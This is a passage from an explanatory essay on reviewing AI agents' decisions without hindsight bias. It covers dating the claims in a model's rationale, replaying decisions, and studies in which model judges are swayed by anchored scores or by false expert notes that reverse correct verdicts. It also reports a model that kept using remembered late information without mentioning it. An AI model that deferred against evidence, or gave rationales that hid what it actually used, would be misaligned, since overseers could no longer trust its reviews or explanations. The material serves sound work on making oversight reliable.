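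Suppose an explanation of the export contains two claims, "A had the better record" and "A timed out". A model given neither claim picks A with probability 0.5. Given only the record, it picks A with probability 0.9, given only the timeout, 0.4, and given both, 0.8. The record adds 0.4 whether it comes first or second, and the timeout subtracts 0.1 either way. Only the timeout claim is late, so late claims make up half of the explanation by count but 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 20%, by weight.

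The researchers applied this to forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4 for 98 US Supreme Court cases, 152 basketball contracts and 100 rankings of five shares over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. One prompt mentioned no cut-off date and another told the model to use only earlier information. A third system, TimeSPEC, checked every claim against dated sources and made its final forecast from the claims that passed. These are the weighted shares of late information:

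| Task | No cut-off mentioned | Instruction to respect the cut-off | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Basketball salaries | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Share rankings | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

Claim dating can miss late information that a model uses but doesn't mention. The instruction removed four fifths of the late information from the rationales, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.54 to 0.52. With TimeSPEC, it fell to 0.17. The instructed model probably still used what it remembered about the pandemic even after it stopped mentioning the pandemic. Nie found a similar result when models answered questions as of an earlier date.

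Dating the facts in an agent's explanation is easier than dating those in a forecast about public events, because the record shows when each input reached the agent. A reviewer should date only the claims that the agent gives as reasons, since a sound explanation can also mention the later timeout. Like the random codes in the clinical audit, this check misses a reason such as "I chose A out of habit", which contains no late fact.

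### Replaying the decision

In a replay, the software restores the stored inputs and lets the model choose again, but stops before the call runs so that it doesn't export the data twice or delete another volume. If a reviewer thinks any careful agent would have picked B, replays can show how often this agent picks it.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one replay is weak evidence. An agent that chooses A 80% of the time and B otherwise will choose B in about one replay out of five. Even if 20 replays all choose A, the true rate for B could be as high as 14%. Some providers allow the randomness to be turned off, but a replay then shows the model's most likely choice, which may not be the one it originally made. Replays can therefore help estimate how often an agent makes a choice, but they can't show why it made a particular one.

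If the model has changed since the decision, the replay describes a different decision-maker, and the operator may not know this. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) could not fully observe the providers' hidden instructions, sampling settings or random seeds, and could not rule out changes to the service behind an unchanged model name. For important decisions, the software could run a batch of replays the same night, before the outcome is known, to provide a baseline from the original system for later replays.

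### Can models review decisions?

A company could have models review far more decisions than people could, and software can completely hide the outcomes from the models. Evidence is mixed on how models react when they do learn the outcome.

Jhang's study mainly tests whether asking a model for several estimates improves its judgment, but one experiment tested hindsight directly. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. Models first estimated how likely each sequel was. In separate calls, they were told that one sequel had happened and asked to estimate its probability again, ignoring the outcome and judging from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would have raised the second estimate.

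When told to set the outcome aside, all four set-ups tested this way (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash) made their second estimate slightly lower rather than higher. The upper limits on the average shift ranged from −0.3 to −2.4 percentage points. When Jhang left out that instruction, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points and those of Gemini's higher setting by 0.9. The instruction may have made the models overcorrect, though Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The models may also have seen the public test items in training.

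These results are a good reason not to assume that current models share the large hindsight effects of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. But the models in these tests estimated the probability of everyday events and did not rate decisions or explain their own.

Earlier verdicts affect model reviewers more clearly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

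The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary, and neither reduced the effect. The previous score lowered its rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores. The warning did work on another task, in which GPT-4.1 classified business messages that people had already labelled. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. A company would have to test such a warning on its own reviews. The models didn't know that the previous scores were random, so some deference to them was reasonable.

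Reviewers can still be swayed when they have tools to check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that judged whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. When the researchers added a false note that an expert had reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent.

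In 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges also reversed more often when they had investigated for longer, although harder cases could explain both the longer investigations and the reversals. On four of the five sets of tasks, the note turned correct passes into fails more easily than correct fails into passes.

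The note falsely claimed success rather than truthfully reporting a decision's outcome, so these rates don't measure outcome bias. They are still relevant to what a reviewer's file should contain. An agent's morning confession, "I was careless", is also a confident claim about its performance, so the file should leave it out. The wording of the request matters too, because Brown and colleagues found that asserting a fault influenced the judge much more than asking it to check for one. It is therefore safer to ask a reviewer to check whether the agent compared the tools than to state that it didn't.

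A model reviewer with tools could also discover the outcome by opening the live reliability log, so its tools should have access only to a copy of the files as they stood before the call. If a reviewer already knows the result, showing it both possible outcomes or adding a note on decision quality may help, but in earlier experiments neither worked for every model.

### When investigators need the outcome

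Accident investigators need to know the outcome because they use the damage to work out where to look. At PocketOS, the lost data drew attention to the token's broad permissions and the missing confirmation step. But finding out what led to the loss and how to prevent another is a different task from judging whether the agent chose well given what it knew. Choosing tool A was one cause of the failed export, since tool B might have worked that night, but it was still the right choice. The best remedy may be an automatic retry.

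Keeping information from investigators also has a drawback. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, when the judge's first verdict was wrong, the expert's note pointed to the correct one, and the judge corrected 30% of those verdicts. About a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut corrections from 30% to 12%. Investigators who ignored the outcome would lose similar cues to look again.

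Some people can't avoid learning information that could sway their judgment. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is unclear how police could keep background information from investigators at a scene. In a forensic laboratory, a case manager who knows the background can pass on to the examiner only what the examiner needs.

The same division would suit a long agent log, where nobody could review every decision blind. An investigator who knows about the damage finds the choices that contributed to it, mixes them with other choices from the same run so that the selection doesn't reveal the outcome, and sends them all to a reviewer who doesn't know about the damage. If the investigator later finds that a notice about tool A was in the agent's inbox, the reviewer can take that into account without knowing whether the export failed.
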